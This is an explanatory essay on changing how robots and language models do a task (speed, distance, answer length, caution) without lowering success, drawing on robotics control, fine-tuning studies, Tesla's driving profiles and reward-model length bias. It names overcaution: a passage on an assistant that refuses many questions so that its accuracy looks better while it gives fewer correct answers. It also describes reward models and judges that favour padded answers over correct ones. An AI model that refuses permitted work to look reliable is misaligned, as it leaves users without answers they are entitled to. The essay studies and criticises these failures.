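# Separating preferences about how a task is done from whether it succeeds

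## What it means to change how a task is done without changing whether it succeeds

People often want to change how an AI system does a task without changing the goal. For example, a delivery robot may carry parcels along a hospital corridor on time but pass so close to visitors that they flinch, so the hospital asks for it to keep more distance. An AI assistant may answer questions about medicines correctly but at four times the length users want, so they ask it to write less. The robot should still deliver parcels to the right ward, and the assistant should still answer correctly.

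Following either request can cause the task itself to go wrong. The robot may keep its new distance by waiting behind every visitor until the delivery is late, and the assistant may save words by leaving out the warning about alcohol. Describing these failures precisely requires a few terms.

A manner preference is a wish about how a system carries out a task (its speed, caution, distance, length or tone) that leaves the goal unchanged. Task success means that the system reached the stated goal, whatever its manner. Competence is how reliably the system succeeds over a defined range of tasks and conditions. A robot that brings one parcel has succeeded, but judging its competence requires measuring how often it delivers parcels by day, at night and during visiting hours. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for simulated household robot arms, makes the same distinction.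 In it, a robot satisfies a preference by choosing, among the movements that complete the task, one that also suits the user. If the task is to put a mug on the table, "avoid a particular area of the table" counts as a preference because the mug ends up on the table either way.

That definition takes for granted that several movements complete the task. Sometimes only one does, and then the preference has nothing to choose from.

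### Slack and separability

A system's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. For a language model, the policy is the trained network and its instructions, which together turn a conversation into a reply.

Suppose the present system succeeds at a rate S₀, and its owner will put up with a loss of at most ε. Collect every policy π whose success S(π) is at least S₀ − ε. Then note the manner M(π) of each policy in the collection, say its average distance from people in metres, or its words per answer. The values that turn up are the slack: the range of manners open to the system while its success stays above the chosen floor. A manner is separately adjustable over a range R if every value in R turns up:

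for every m in R, some policy π has M(π) = m and S(π) ≥ S₀ − ε.

So "separable" means little without a stated range, floor and set of conditions. The hospital robot may have plenty of slack at night and almost none at visiting time, when keeping a two-metre berth in a three-metre corridor leaves it no room to pass. Raising ε can only increase the slack, because more policies then clear the floor. Averages can also hide important failures. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions and fails only the five in which a warning mattered has lost half a percent of its success, which most owners would accept. For a skill like giving warnings, the floor has to apply to the skill itself.

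The discussion so far covers only whether a suitable policy exists, but in practice the tuning method must also produce it. When a developer tunes the current system, the result may have the new manner but fewer of the old skills, even though a better policy was available.

If one tuned system adopts the new manner and succeeds as often as before, that shows, up to measurement error, that a policy can combine that manner with the old success rate. A tuned system that has lost skill is much less conclusive, because there may be no such policy, or training may have failed to find one. People who argue about whether style reduces accuracy can easily be addressing different questions, with one side considering what is possible and the other what the usual methods produce.

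### A case where the separation is exact

Robotics offers an example of this separation that is simple enough to check with pencil and paper. Many robot arms are redundant, meaning they have more joints than their task needs. A human arm is redundant too, which is why the elbow can still swing while a fingertip stays in place on a table.

Write J for the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the robot's hand (its Jacobian). In a redundant arm many different joint motions produce the same hand motion, and the following formula generates all of them:

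joint motion = J⁺ · (task motion) + (I − J⁺J) · (preferred motion)

Here J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, gives the smallest joint motion that does the task, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a motion unchanged. The factor (I − J⁺J) removes the part of the preferred motion that would move the hand and keeps the rest. Jia's *Tutorial on Robotic Manipulator Control* proves in one line that what remains does not move the hand: J(I − J⁺J) = J − JJ⁺J = J − J = 0. The remaining motion lies in the null space of J, the set of joint motions that leave the hand still, so engineers call this null-space control.

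The simplest example has two sliding joints, one mounted on the other like a drawer inside a drawer, so the hand's speed is the sum of the two joint speeds and J = [1 1]. The task is to move the hand at speed 1. The pseudoinverse splits this speed evenly between the joints, giving (0.5, 0.5). Suppose we add a preference for the first joint to move 0.4 faster, written (0.4, 0). Without the filter, this would raise the hand's speed to 1.4. The filter changes the preference to (0.2, −0.2), so the second joint slows down by as much as the first speeds up. The resulting joint speeds are (0.7, 0.3), which still sum to 1.

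If the joints had no limits, any motion of the form (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t) would do the task. Real joints do have limits. If each is capped at 0.6, t can only range from −0.1 to 0.1, so the arm cannot fully satisfy the preference, which asked for t = 0.2. With a cap of 0.5, only the motion with t = 0 does the task, and with any lower cap, the arm cannot do the task at full speed.

The capped arm also shows that a controller can miss a solution that exists. A crude controller that computes (0.7, 0.3) and clips the first joint to its limit of 0.6 moves the hand at 0.9 instead of the required 1. Yet (0.6, 0.4) obeys both caps, does the whole task and satisfies half of the preference. *Control of Redundant Robots under Hard Joint Constraints* (Flacco, De Luca and Khatib, 2015) describes this failure in real arms, where clipping commands distorts the task and can upset the order of priorities. The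 paper's method fixes the joint that most exceeds its limit at that limit, recomputes the others, and repeats one joint at a time. It slows the task down only when no allowed joint motion can achieve it at full speed. On the capped arm, this method gives (0.6, 0.4).

The velocity formula is decades old. In *Obstacle Avoidance for Kinematically Redundant Manipulators in Dynamically Varying Environments*, Maciejewski and Klein (1985) cite Liégeois (1977) for the idea of using an arm's spare motion for a secondary goal, and they apply it to something close to the hospital's request. At each moment, their program found the point on the arm nearest to an obstacle and assigned it a velocity directly away from the obstacle. In simulation, the hand of a redundant arm stayed on its prescribed path while a triangular obstacle moved through the workspace. Maciejewski and Klein also note that some tasks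 force the arm against the obstacle however well it folds itself, and then the primary goal must change. Within a set distance of the obstacle, their controller suspends the task altogether.

Khatib (1987) extended the approach from speeds to forces. The filter for forces must account for how mass is distributed along the arm, or the preferred torques would still accelerate the hand. *Robot planning and control* (Khatib, Quinlan and Williams, 1997) describes the resulting internal motions as driven by torques "guaranteed not to alter the end effector's dynamic behavior", where the end effector is the hand or tool. *CRISP* (2025), a set of controllers for arms that run learned policies, still offers the technique for limiting unnecessary motion and keeping the joints near a resting position.

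The guarantee protects the task but does little to ensure that the preference is met. *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level* (Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler, 2022) describes several problems. In some positions, the preference has no effect. The arm may also jump suddenly from one posture to another. When the hand traces a closed loop, the joints can end up in a different position from where they started, because the formula calculates the motion at each moment without considering the whole path.

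All of this requires writing J down. For a large language model, nobody has a matrix for identifying which changes don't affect correctness, so developers change the model by other means and then test the effects.

### How developers change a model's manner

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large amount of text. All later training is called post-training, and its two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts and the responses they want, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) so that it imitates those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers who want shorter answers can supply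 short example responses in supervised fine-tuning or deduct points for length in reinforcement learning.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many developers train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and add a correction, built from two thin matrices, to selected weight matrices. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used corrections of rank 8 on four open models. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, which has 16 million entries, a rank-8 correction needs 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapters this small can still change a model's behaviour a good deal.

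A system prompt doesn't change the weights. It is a set of standing instructions, such as "answer in two sentences", placed before the user's message. Developers can also change the activations, the internal numbers that each layer of the network computes. Unlike the weights, which stay the same between conversations, activations are computed anew for each piece of text. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the weights or activations to shift a trait. Developers increasingly use these methods to train robots too, since vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can also be fine-tuned and given written preferences.

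Researchers usually report the results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the increase is five percentage points, although the model now makes 50% more errors.

### The claim that fine-tuning teaches mainly format

A developer who fine-tunes a model for tone and then checks only the tone is assuming that style and substance are independent. Ibrahim and colleagues, who describe the assumption in these terms, found that training for warmth raised error rates, which is a reason to question it. But the assumption also has support, the best known of which dates from 2023.

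In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%.

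This result is encouraging for preferences about how a task is done. If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, then fine-tuning for a different format should leave the model's knowledge unchanged. But the measurement is weak, because asking people which of two answers they prefer doesn't separate how a task was done from whether it succeeded, and open-ended prompts seldom have an answer that one can mark wrong.

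Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated how a task is done from whether it succeeds. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked problems in school mathematics. On a standard mathematics test, the first copy scored 14.7% and the second 46.5%. Yet a GPT-4o judge rated the first copy's answers better 84.4% of the time and the second copy's better 0.24% of the time. (On questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, the judge did rate the more accurate model's answers higher.) Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples increased. The hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for format, but they judge it an over-simplification at best as an account of everything that fine-tuning does.

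Part of the quarrel was about words, since nobody had said what "knowledge" or "superficial" meant. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) set out to measure how much of the change is superficial, and counted as superficial whatever a model gains from retraining its output layer alone. Reasoning tasks turned out to need more than that. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the output layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line. They propose to count information. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to that model's weights:

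C(T at score δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that, given the weights θ, scores at least δ on task T.

Under the hypothesis, many hard tasks become simple once the program may use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the true minimum program length, so the reported figures are upper limits, but they are low. The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

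Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this result as support for LIMA. But if half a kilobyte can more than double a model's score, a small change cannot be assumed to leave competence unaffected, and a style adapter holds far more than half a kilobyte. The choice of training method does not determine what kind of change takes place either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may only amplify what was already there.

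The most recent evidence comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares what models have stored with what they answer. It tested six base models and their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations. One task was to tell whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering d′, a measure of discrimination that is zero at chance, by 0.34. Post-training helped on another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true. The base models' activations already held the answer, but several of the models used it only after post-training.

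The first half of the 2023 hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well, since the knowledge mostly stayed where pretraining had put it. This is little reassurance to anyone tuning for style, because task success depends on the answer, and a patient who gets the wrong dose is not helped by a correct one somewhere in the activations. Laubrock also tested how little it takes to shift the answers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

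## Stating a preference so that the task stays the same

Someone who asks for "a faster robot" or "a more careful assistant" usually has not decided what the system may give up in exchange. If nobody decides, the trade-off will be an accident of training. Deciding beforehand means checking that the request is about how the task is done, and then choosing how much success, if any, the system may give up to satisfy it.

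### A test for sorting requests

The test for a manner preference starts with a list of the outcomes that count as success, written without mentioning manner. The next step is to take successful runs of the task, change only the manner as requested, and look for any that now fail. If none fail, the request is a manner preference. If some fail, it is a manner preference only over the range where nothing fails, and beyond that range it changes the task. This test requires only a clear goal and some imagination, so it can come before any training, whereas measuring slack requires a system to measure.

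Suppose the hospital robot has to bring blood samples to the laboratory within ten minutes. It can cut the trip from six minutes to four and still succeed. At some higher speed, the samples shake so much that the laboratory can't use them, and the task fails even though the robot reaches the right door. The robot can keep two metres from people in a wide lobby, but doing so in the corridor at visiting time would make the delivery fail. Similarly, an assistant can shorten its answer about a medicine from 200 words to 50 if the dose and the alcohol warning both fit. At ten words, it would probably have to leave one out. Speed, distance and length can each be changed by degrees until the task fails, and the request can include the limit, such as "under 50 words, but always with the dose and the warnings".

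Caution is harder to request without changing the task, because the most cautious behaviour is to do nothing. A robot that waits for ever never bumps into anyone, and an assistant that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer, so both fully satisfy the request for caution without doing their task.

The obvious statistics can hide this. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly. A more cautious version declines 40 of the questions, including eight of the ten that the first version got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 90% to 97%, but the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 58. Excessive refusal is a common fault in language models, and a developer who tracks only wrong answers will see them fall from ten to two and count the change as an improvement.

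Counting every refusal or stop as a failure would be wrong too. A robot should stop when a child runs in front of it, and an assistant should decline to guess a dose it doesn't know. The goal must therefore specify when inaction is acceptable, for example with a delivery deadline that pauses while people block the corridor, or a list of question types that the assistant must answer. The test then works again. Checking a dose twice, slowing down near doorways and admitting uncertainty are all ways of doing the task. Declining a question on the list changes the goal, and anyone who wants that should ask for it as a change of goal. Maciejewski and Klein specified when their robot arm may stop by fixing the distance from an obstacle at which it suspends its task.

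Most goals also include conditions that nobody mentions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to "clean the kitchen", whose owner expects, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia. In another example, a robot picks up a bag of chips so forcefully that it crushes them. If the goal is only to lift the bag, a firmer grip is a matter of manner and passes the test, but for someone who wants to eat the chips, it can make the task fail. Sinha and colleagues think it infeasible to list all such common-sense conditions, so passing the test means only that a request breaks none of the conditions that someone wrote down.

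### A user whose preference fails the task

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated robots that keep learning from several users' corrections after deployment. In one task, the robot picks up an object, carries it through either of two gaps in a wall and puts it down inside a goal band. The users are programs with fixed preferences. User A prefers the low gap and a low position in the band. User B prefers the high gap and a high position, and user C prefers the high gap, a middle position and a slow speed. These preferences are compatible with the task because it allows either gap and any position in the band.

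User H also prefers a particular gap, but wants the object dropped just outside the band. A robot can follow H's preference about the gap and still deliver the object, but it fails the task if it follows H's preference about the drop. The test therefore has to be applied to each request separately, because the same person can make both kinds.

The learning system had no way to separate corrections towards the edge of the band from corrections past it. Whenever a user objected, it stored the situation with the action the user wanted and trained on the pair, so both kinds of correction had the same form.

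In a second task, a simulated three-joint arm placed objects on a shelf. It succeeded in 92% of attempts before any corrections and 33% after corrections from A, B and H. An arm corrected only by A and B succeeded in 60%, so 32 percentage points of the loss came from learning from A and B, whose wishes the task allowed. These were small networks with scripted users, and a larger model might lose less. Still, a request that passes the sorting test can lead to more failures once a model is trained to follow it.

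Pathak and Krishna also looked at what happens when H leaves and the others go on correcting the robot. The bad drops soon faded, because every remaining user objected to them. H's choice of gap lasted longer. When all the remaining users preferred the other gap, about 15% of the habit remained after eight more rounds, because H's old corrections were still in the training data. Deleting those corrections removed nearly all of it.

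### The rolling stop

Nobody would defend H's drop position, but with cars, people have disagreed about what the goal includes. In October 2020, Tesla gave the test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), a "rolling stop" function, which let the car drive through junctions where every road has a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Tesla presented this as part of a driving style. According to the profile descriptions that InsideEVs quoted, "Chill" meant a larger following distance and fewer lane changes, while under the other two, "Average" and "Assertive", the car "may perform rolling stops".

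Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven preconditions for the function. The driver had to have enabled it. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph, with good visibility, no relevant cars moving near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. In effect, Tesla was trying to confine the preference to places with slack. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function through a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function.

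The rolling stop may well pass the sorting test if the goal is to arrive without hitting anyone, but it fails if the goal includes obeying the law, even at an empty junction, because none of the seven conditions makes it legal to skip the stop. Motor Authority noted that the manoeuvre is illegal in most states, although Tesla's recall report listed only the risk of collision as the safety problem. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators again cited failures to stop completely in a larger recall a year later, which covered 362,758 cars.

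Tesla has dropped the rolling stop but kept driving profiles, and the dispute is now about speed. The current manual page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles, from "Sloth", the default, to "Mad Max". Sloth is the only one described as keeping the car under the speed limit. In October 2025, drivers posted clips of cars in Mad Max mode speeding and rolling through stop signs, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

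The agency had already opened a broader investigation that month, covering about 2.9 million cars and 58 incident reports. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), deals mainly with red lights and wrong lanes. It does not mention profiles, so it is not evidence that the faster settings caused those violations. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek.

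Each new profile also sets both the car's speed and how often it changes lanes, whereas drivers could once adjust the speed separately. In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a reviewer found that the Standard profile drove 5 to 10 mph over the limit. A driver who likes how Standard changes lanes but wants to keep to the limit has no setting to choose. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has ruled out restoring the separate control and called it an "anti pattern", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026).

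European regulators have restricted the preference. Tesla's software in Europe could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, urged EU countries to reject the system's speed functions. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's transport ministry, in talks with Tesla in September 2026, agreed to accept up to 10% over the limit on the grounds that small excesses can smooth traffic. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the Dutch vehicle authority approved a cut to 10% in November. EU countries may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). A stated percentage is at least clearer than leaving the amount to a profile called Hurry, but a car going 10% over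 the limit is still speeding, so the German ministry has in effect loosened the goal.

### Ranking manner against success

Even a preference that passes the sorting test may lower the success rate, as A's and B's did, so its owner has to decide how much success to trade for it. Suppose a developer has three policies for a delivery robot and wants fast deliveries. One option is a weighted sum, which subtracts a penalty for each second from the success rate:

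score = success − w × seconds

| Policy | Success | Time | Score at w = 0.01 | Score at w = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 98% | 60 s | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 97% | 45 s | 0.52 | **0.88** |
| Fast | 88% | 30 s | **0.58** | 0.82 |

With a weight of 0.01, the fast policy scores highest, although it fails four times as often as the medium one. This weight makes one second worth one percentage point of success, so saving 15 seconds outweighs losing nine points. Few hospitals would knowingly accept that trade, but 0.01 looks small in a line of code. With a weight of 0.002, a percentage point is worth five seconds and the medium policy scores highest, as it does for any weight between about 0.0007 and 0.006.

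A time penalty weight that suits one job can work badly for another. At a weight of 0.01 per second, a delivery that takes more than 100 seconds scores less than 0 even if it is certain to succeed, while a robot that gives up immediately scores 0. The highest-scoring policy on long routes is therefore not to set out.

Some policies also lose to another policy at every weight. If the medium policy succeeded only 92% of the time, it would need a weight above 0.004 to beat the slow policy and below 0.0027 to beat the fast one, so an owner who wanted dependable 45-second deliveries could not get them by adjusting w.

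Weighted sums are nevertheless common, and they can work. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used one to fine-tune a vision-language-action model. The method scored each run by adding three weighted terms: how well the run met a chosen aim such as safety, how probable the run was under the model, and whether it succeeded. It then trained the model to favour its high-scoring runs over its low-scoring ones. Success rates rose in tests, and the method also cut collisions by 37% when the aim was safety and shortened runs by 11% when the aim was efficiency. But a successful run could still score below a failed one if its probability under the model was low enough, because the probability term is a logarithm with no lower limit.

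With a constraint, a developer doesn't have to decide how much success is worth relative to speed. "Succeed at least 96% of the time, then be as fast as possible" rules out the fast policy and picks the medium one. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives the standard theory, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) adapts it to neural networks. Work on safe robots usually maximises the task reward while limiting unwanted events such as collisions. To change how a task is done while protecting competence, a developer can instead constrain the success rate and maximise the preferred manner.

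A constraint can still have results the robot's owner did not expect. If the robot may choose a policy at random for each trip, the quickest way to meet the 96% floor is to use the fast policy on one trip in nine and the medium policy on the rest. This gives an average success rate of exactly 96% and an average time of 43.3 seconds, but about one parcel in nine travels with a 12% chance of failure. An owner who objects to this has to set the floor for each trip or each ward, not just for the average.

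Strict priority compares policies on success first and considers speed only to break ties. It picks the slow policy, which succeeds one percentage point more often than the medium one but takes 15 seconds longer. Researchers call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied it in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), and Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed more general learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The null-space formula for redundant arms also uses strict priority, and it works well because the ties there are exact.

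Measured success rates seldom tie, and small differences may be due to luck. If the developer tested the slow and medium policies 100 times each, the medium policy would do at least as well as the slow one about four times in ten. Under strict priority, noise would then determine how the task is done. To address this, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) proposed allowing a fixed loss on the higher-priority goal to improve the lower-priority one, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. With an allowance of one percentage point, the medium policy qualifies and is chosen because it is faster than the slow one.

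That allowance plays the same role as ε in the definition of slack. It is probably the best default for most manner preferences, because a hospital manager can understand and argue about "at most one delivery in a hundred", which is hard to do with a weight of 0.002. For a skill such as giving warnings, the allowance may have to be zero.

### Why a harmless bonus cannot choose a manner

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a bonus that provably leaves the task unchanged, but this bonus can't express a preference about how the task is done.

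They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards along the way to help a system learn when the real reward comes only at the end. Careless bonuses backfire. In one case they recount, researchers training a simulated cyclist rewarded it for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng and his co-authors instead give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and reward only changes in potential:

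bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 1, so that all rewards count equally, and the potential is the robot's distance from a visitor in metres. The robot starts three metres away, passes the visitor and ends three metres away on the other side. If it passes at half a metre, it loses 2.5 points as it approaches and regains them as it moves away. If it passes at one and a half metres, it loses and regains 1.5 points. The bonus totals zero on both routes, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer the wider one.

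The same cancellation happens in general. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials at the start and the end. With the final potential set to zero, as is usual, the total is −Φ(start) for every policy, and adding the same number to every score can't change their order. If the close pass and the wide pass were equally good before, they still are, though shaping may affect which one training finds first. No bonus that keeps all the best policies optimal can favor one manner over another, because choosing a manner means ruling some of those policies out.

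Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus on moves between states that does not have this form, there is some task in which none of the policies that are best with the bonus is best for the original goal. A penalty for each second spent within a metre of a visitor would make the robot prefer the wide pass, but it is not guaranteed to preserve the original goal in every task. It may still be safe for a particular task if the penalty is small enough. Among the three delivery policies, any time penalty below about 0.0007 per second leaves the slow policy ranked first, but the developer can work out that limit only after measuring success and time separately.

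## Scoring success and manner separately

A weighted sum of success and manner can rank a robot first even though it fails more often, as happened with the fast delivery policy. The same problem arises when a developer compares a robot before and after retraining, because the developer can't tell from a higher total whether the robot has become worse at its task.

Two separate averages are much better, but they still don't show how the failures overlap. A robot that delivers on 90% of trips and keeps its distance on 90% of trips may do both on 80% to 90% of them. If it does both on only 80%, every failed delivery happened on a trip where the robot kept its distance, which suggests that keeping its distance makes it fail. If it does both on 90%, the two kinds of failure happened on the same trips, probably because of something else, such as a crowded corridor. To tell these cases apart, a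 developer has to score each run for both success and manner and keep the two scores together.

### A robot benchmark with two scores

LIBERO-PeRM, the test suite for simulated household robot arms, scores runs this way. Li and colleagues use 37 preferences of three kinds. Eight motion preferences concern the arm's path, such as moving faster or keeping away from the stove, and a program measures them from the recorded movement. Fourteen skill preferences concern how the arm performs one step, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing an object instead of lifting it. For these, the program checks key points of the movement, and a vision-language model inspects images of the run. The other fifteen are user profiles, facts about a person, such as a liking for dairy products, that should guide the choice of object or place.

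Each run n gets a success score sₙ, which is 1 or 0, and a satisfaction label dₙ, which is 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. The benchmark then reports two averages:

success rate (SR) = average of sₙ

preference satisfaction (SA) = average of sₙ × dₙ

A failed run adds nothing to SA, however considerate the robot was, so a robot can't raise its SA by standing still to be cautious.

Li and colleagues first tested six vision-language-action models without any training on preferences, adding the preference to the written instruction. The strongest of the six was π0.5. Without a preference in the instruction, it succeeded in 97.6% of runs. With one, it did as follows:

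| Kind of preference | SR | SA | SA ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 25% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 100% |

π0.5's SA was about equally low on all three, but the last column shows two different problems. Failed runs count as zero, so SA equals the success rate times the average label of the successful runs, and dividing SA by the success rate gives that average. On motion preferences, π0.5 did the task as reliably as ever but mostly ignored the preference. On user profiles, it failed four runs in five but satisfied the user completely when it succeeded. More training on the household tasks would do little to make the robot follow motion preferences, since it already succeeds at those tasks.

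The ratio can also reverse a ranking based on success. An older model, π0-fast, succeeded in 80% of the runs with motion preferences and had an SA of 27.6%, which gives a ratio of 34.5%. It failed eight times as often as π0.5 but followed the preference somewhat better when it succeeded.

But on its own, the ratio can mislead as badly as SA, because it covers only the successful runs. Suppose a robot succeeds only in roomy kitchens, where keeping away from the stove is easy. If it learns to work in cramped kitchens too, its ratio may fall even though it is no less careful in any kitchen. The 100% for user profiles is likewise based on only a fifth of the runs. It's safest to publish the success rate and the ratio together, since multiplying them gives SA.

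The ratio of a quarter could mean that every successful run received the label ¼, or that one in four received full marks and the rest received zero. It could also have arisen by chance, since a robot arm given no preference will sometimes pass well clear of the stove. Checking this would require scoring the same labels on runs without a preference in the instruction, but Li and colleagues report only success for those runs.

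The user profiles raise a different problem. All six models had identical SR and SA on them, which suggests that the success check already depended heavily on choosing the preferred object, though fine-tuned versions sometimes succeeded without fully satisfying the profile. When a preference determines which object is correct, it comes close to changing the goal, and the two scores largely measure the same thing.

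Length can have a score of its own too. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, settled on the shortest sufficient answer to each, and counted the excess characters:

excess = max(0, length of the reply − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

Across 76 assistants, the typical excess varied about tenfold. The measure isolates length, as Borisov and colleagues intended, so it can only be used alongside a score for correctness. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the shortest sufficient answer is "Canberra", a reply of "Sydney" has an excess of zero, and so does a blank reply.

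### Judges that reward length

A simulator can check whether the mug is on the table, but there is often no comparable check for a language model's answer to an open-ended question. Developers instead use a judge, usually another language model asked to pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, they often use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to score new answers. Both are supposed to measure quality, but an answer's manner also affects their results.

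Length is the best-known case. Borisov and colleagues summarise work from 2023 and 2024 in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help, and GPT-4, as a judge, favoured the longer of two answers of similar quality. In one of these studies, by Chiang and Lee, such judges preferred a long wrong answer to a short right one. If a developer shortens an assistant's answers, a judge may therefore rate them as worse even if every answer is still correct.

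Dubois and colleagues proposed the earlier remedy, the length-controlled win rate, in 2024. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers, and then removed the length term. The adjusted win rates were harder to inflate by writing longer answers and agreed better with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers.

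This works only if length is purely a matter of manner, and often it isn't. Hu and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. If an answer is longer because it includes a twenty-word warning about alcohol, some of its advantage comes from useful content, and a correction for length may remove part of that advantage. A length-controlled win rate estimates which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long, not whether either is correct.

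Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, which do have right answers. For each problem, they prepared a wrong solution (184 words on average), a short correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then counted how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. If a model's scores depend only on correctness, padding should not change this count.

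They also tried to remove the effect of length from inside the models. They averaged the models' activations over long correct solutions, subtracted the average over short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands roughly for length. From each new activation h, they subtracted the part that lies along p:

h − (p · h) p

This is the same kind of filter as the one for redundant arms, which removes the part of a preferred motion that would move the hand. The table gives the accuracies before and after:

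| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long. With the length direction removed, it did no better than chance, so nearly all of its apparent skill at mathematics was a preference for longer text.

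The four newer models had the opposite fault. Padding a correct solution made them more likely to prefer a wrong one, because their developers had overcorrected when choosing training data to remove the preference for length. Using AllenAI's model to train an assistant to be correct would push it towards short answers. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the four models but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B.

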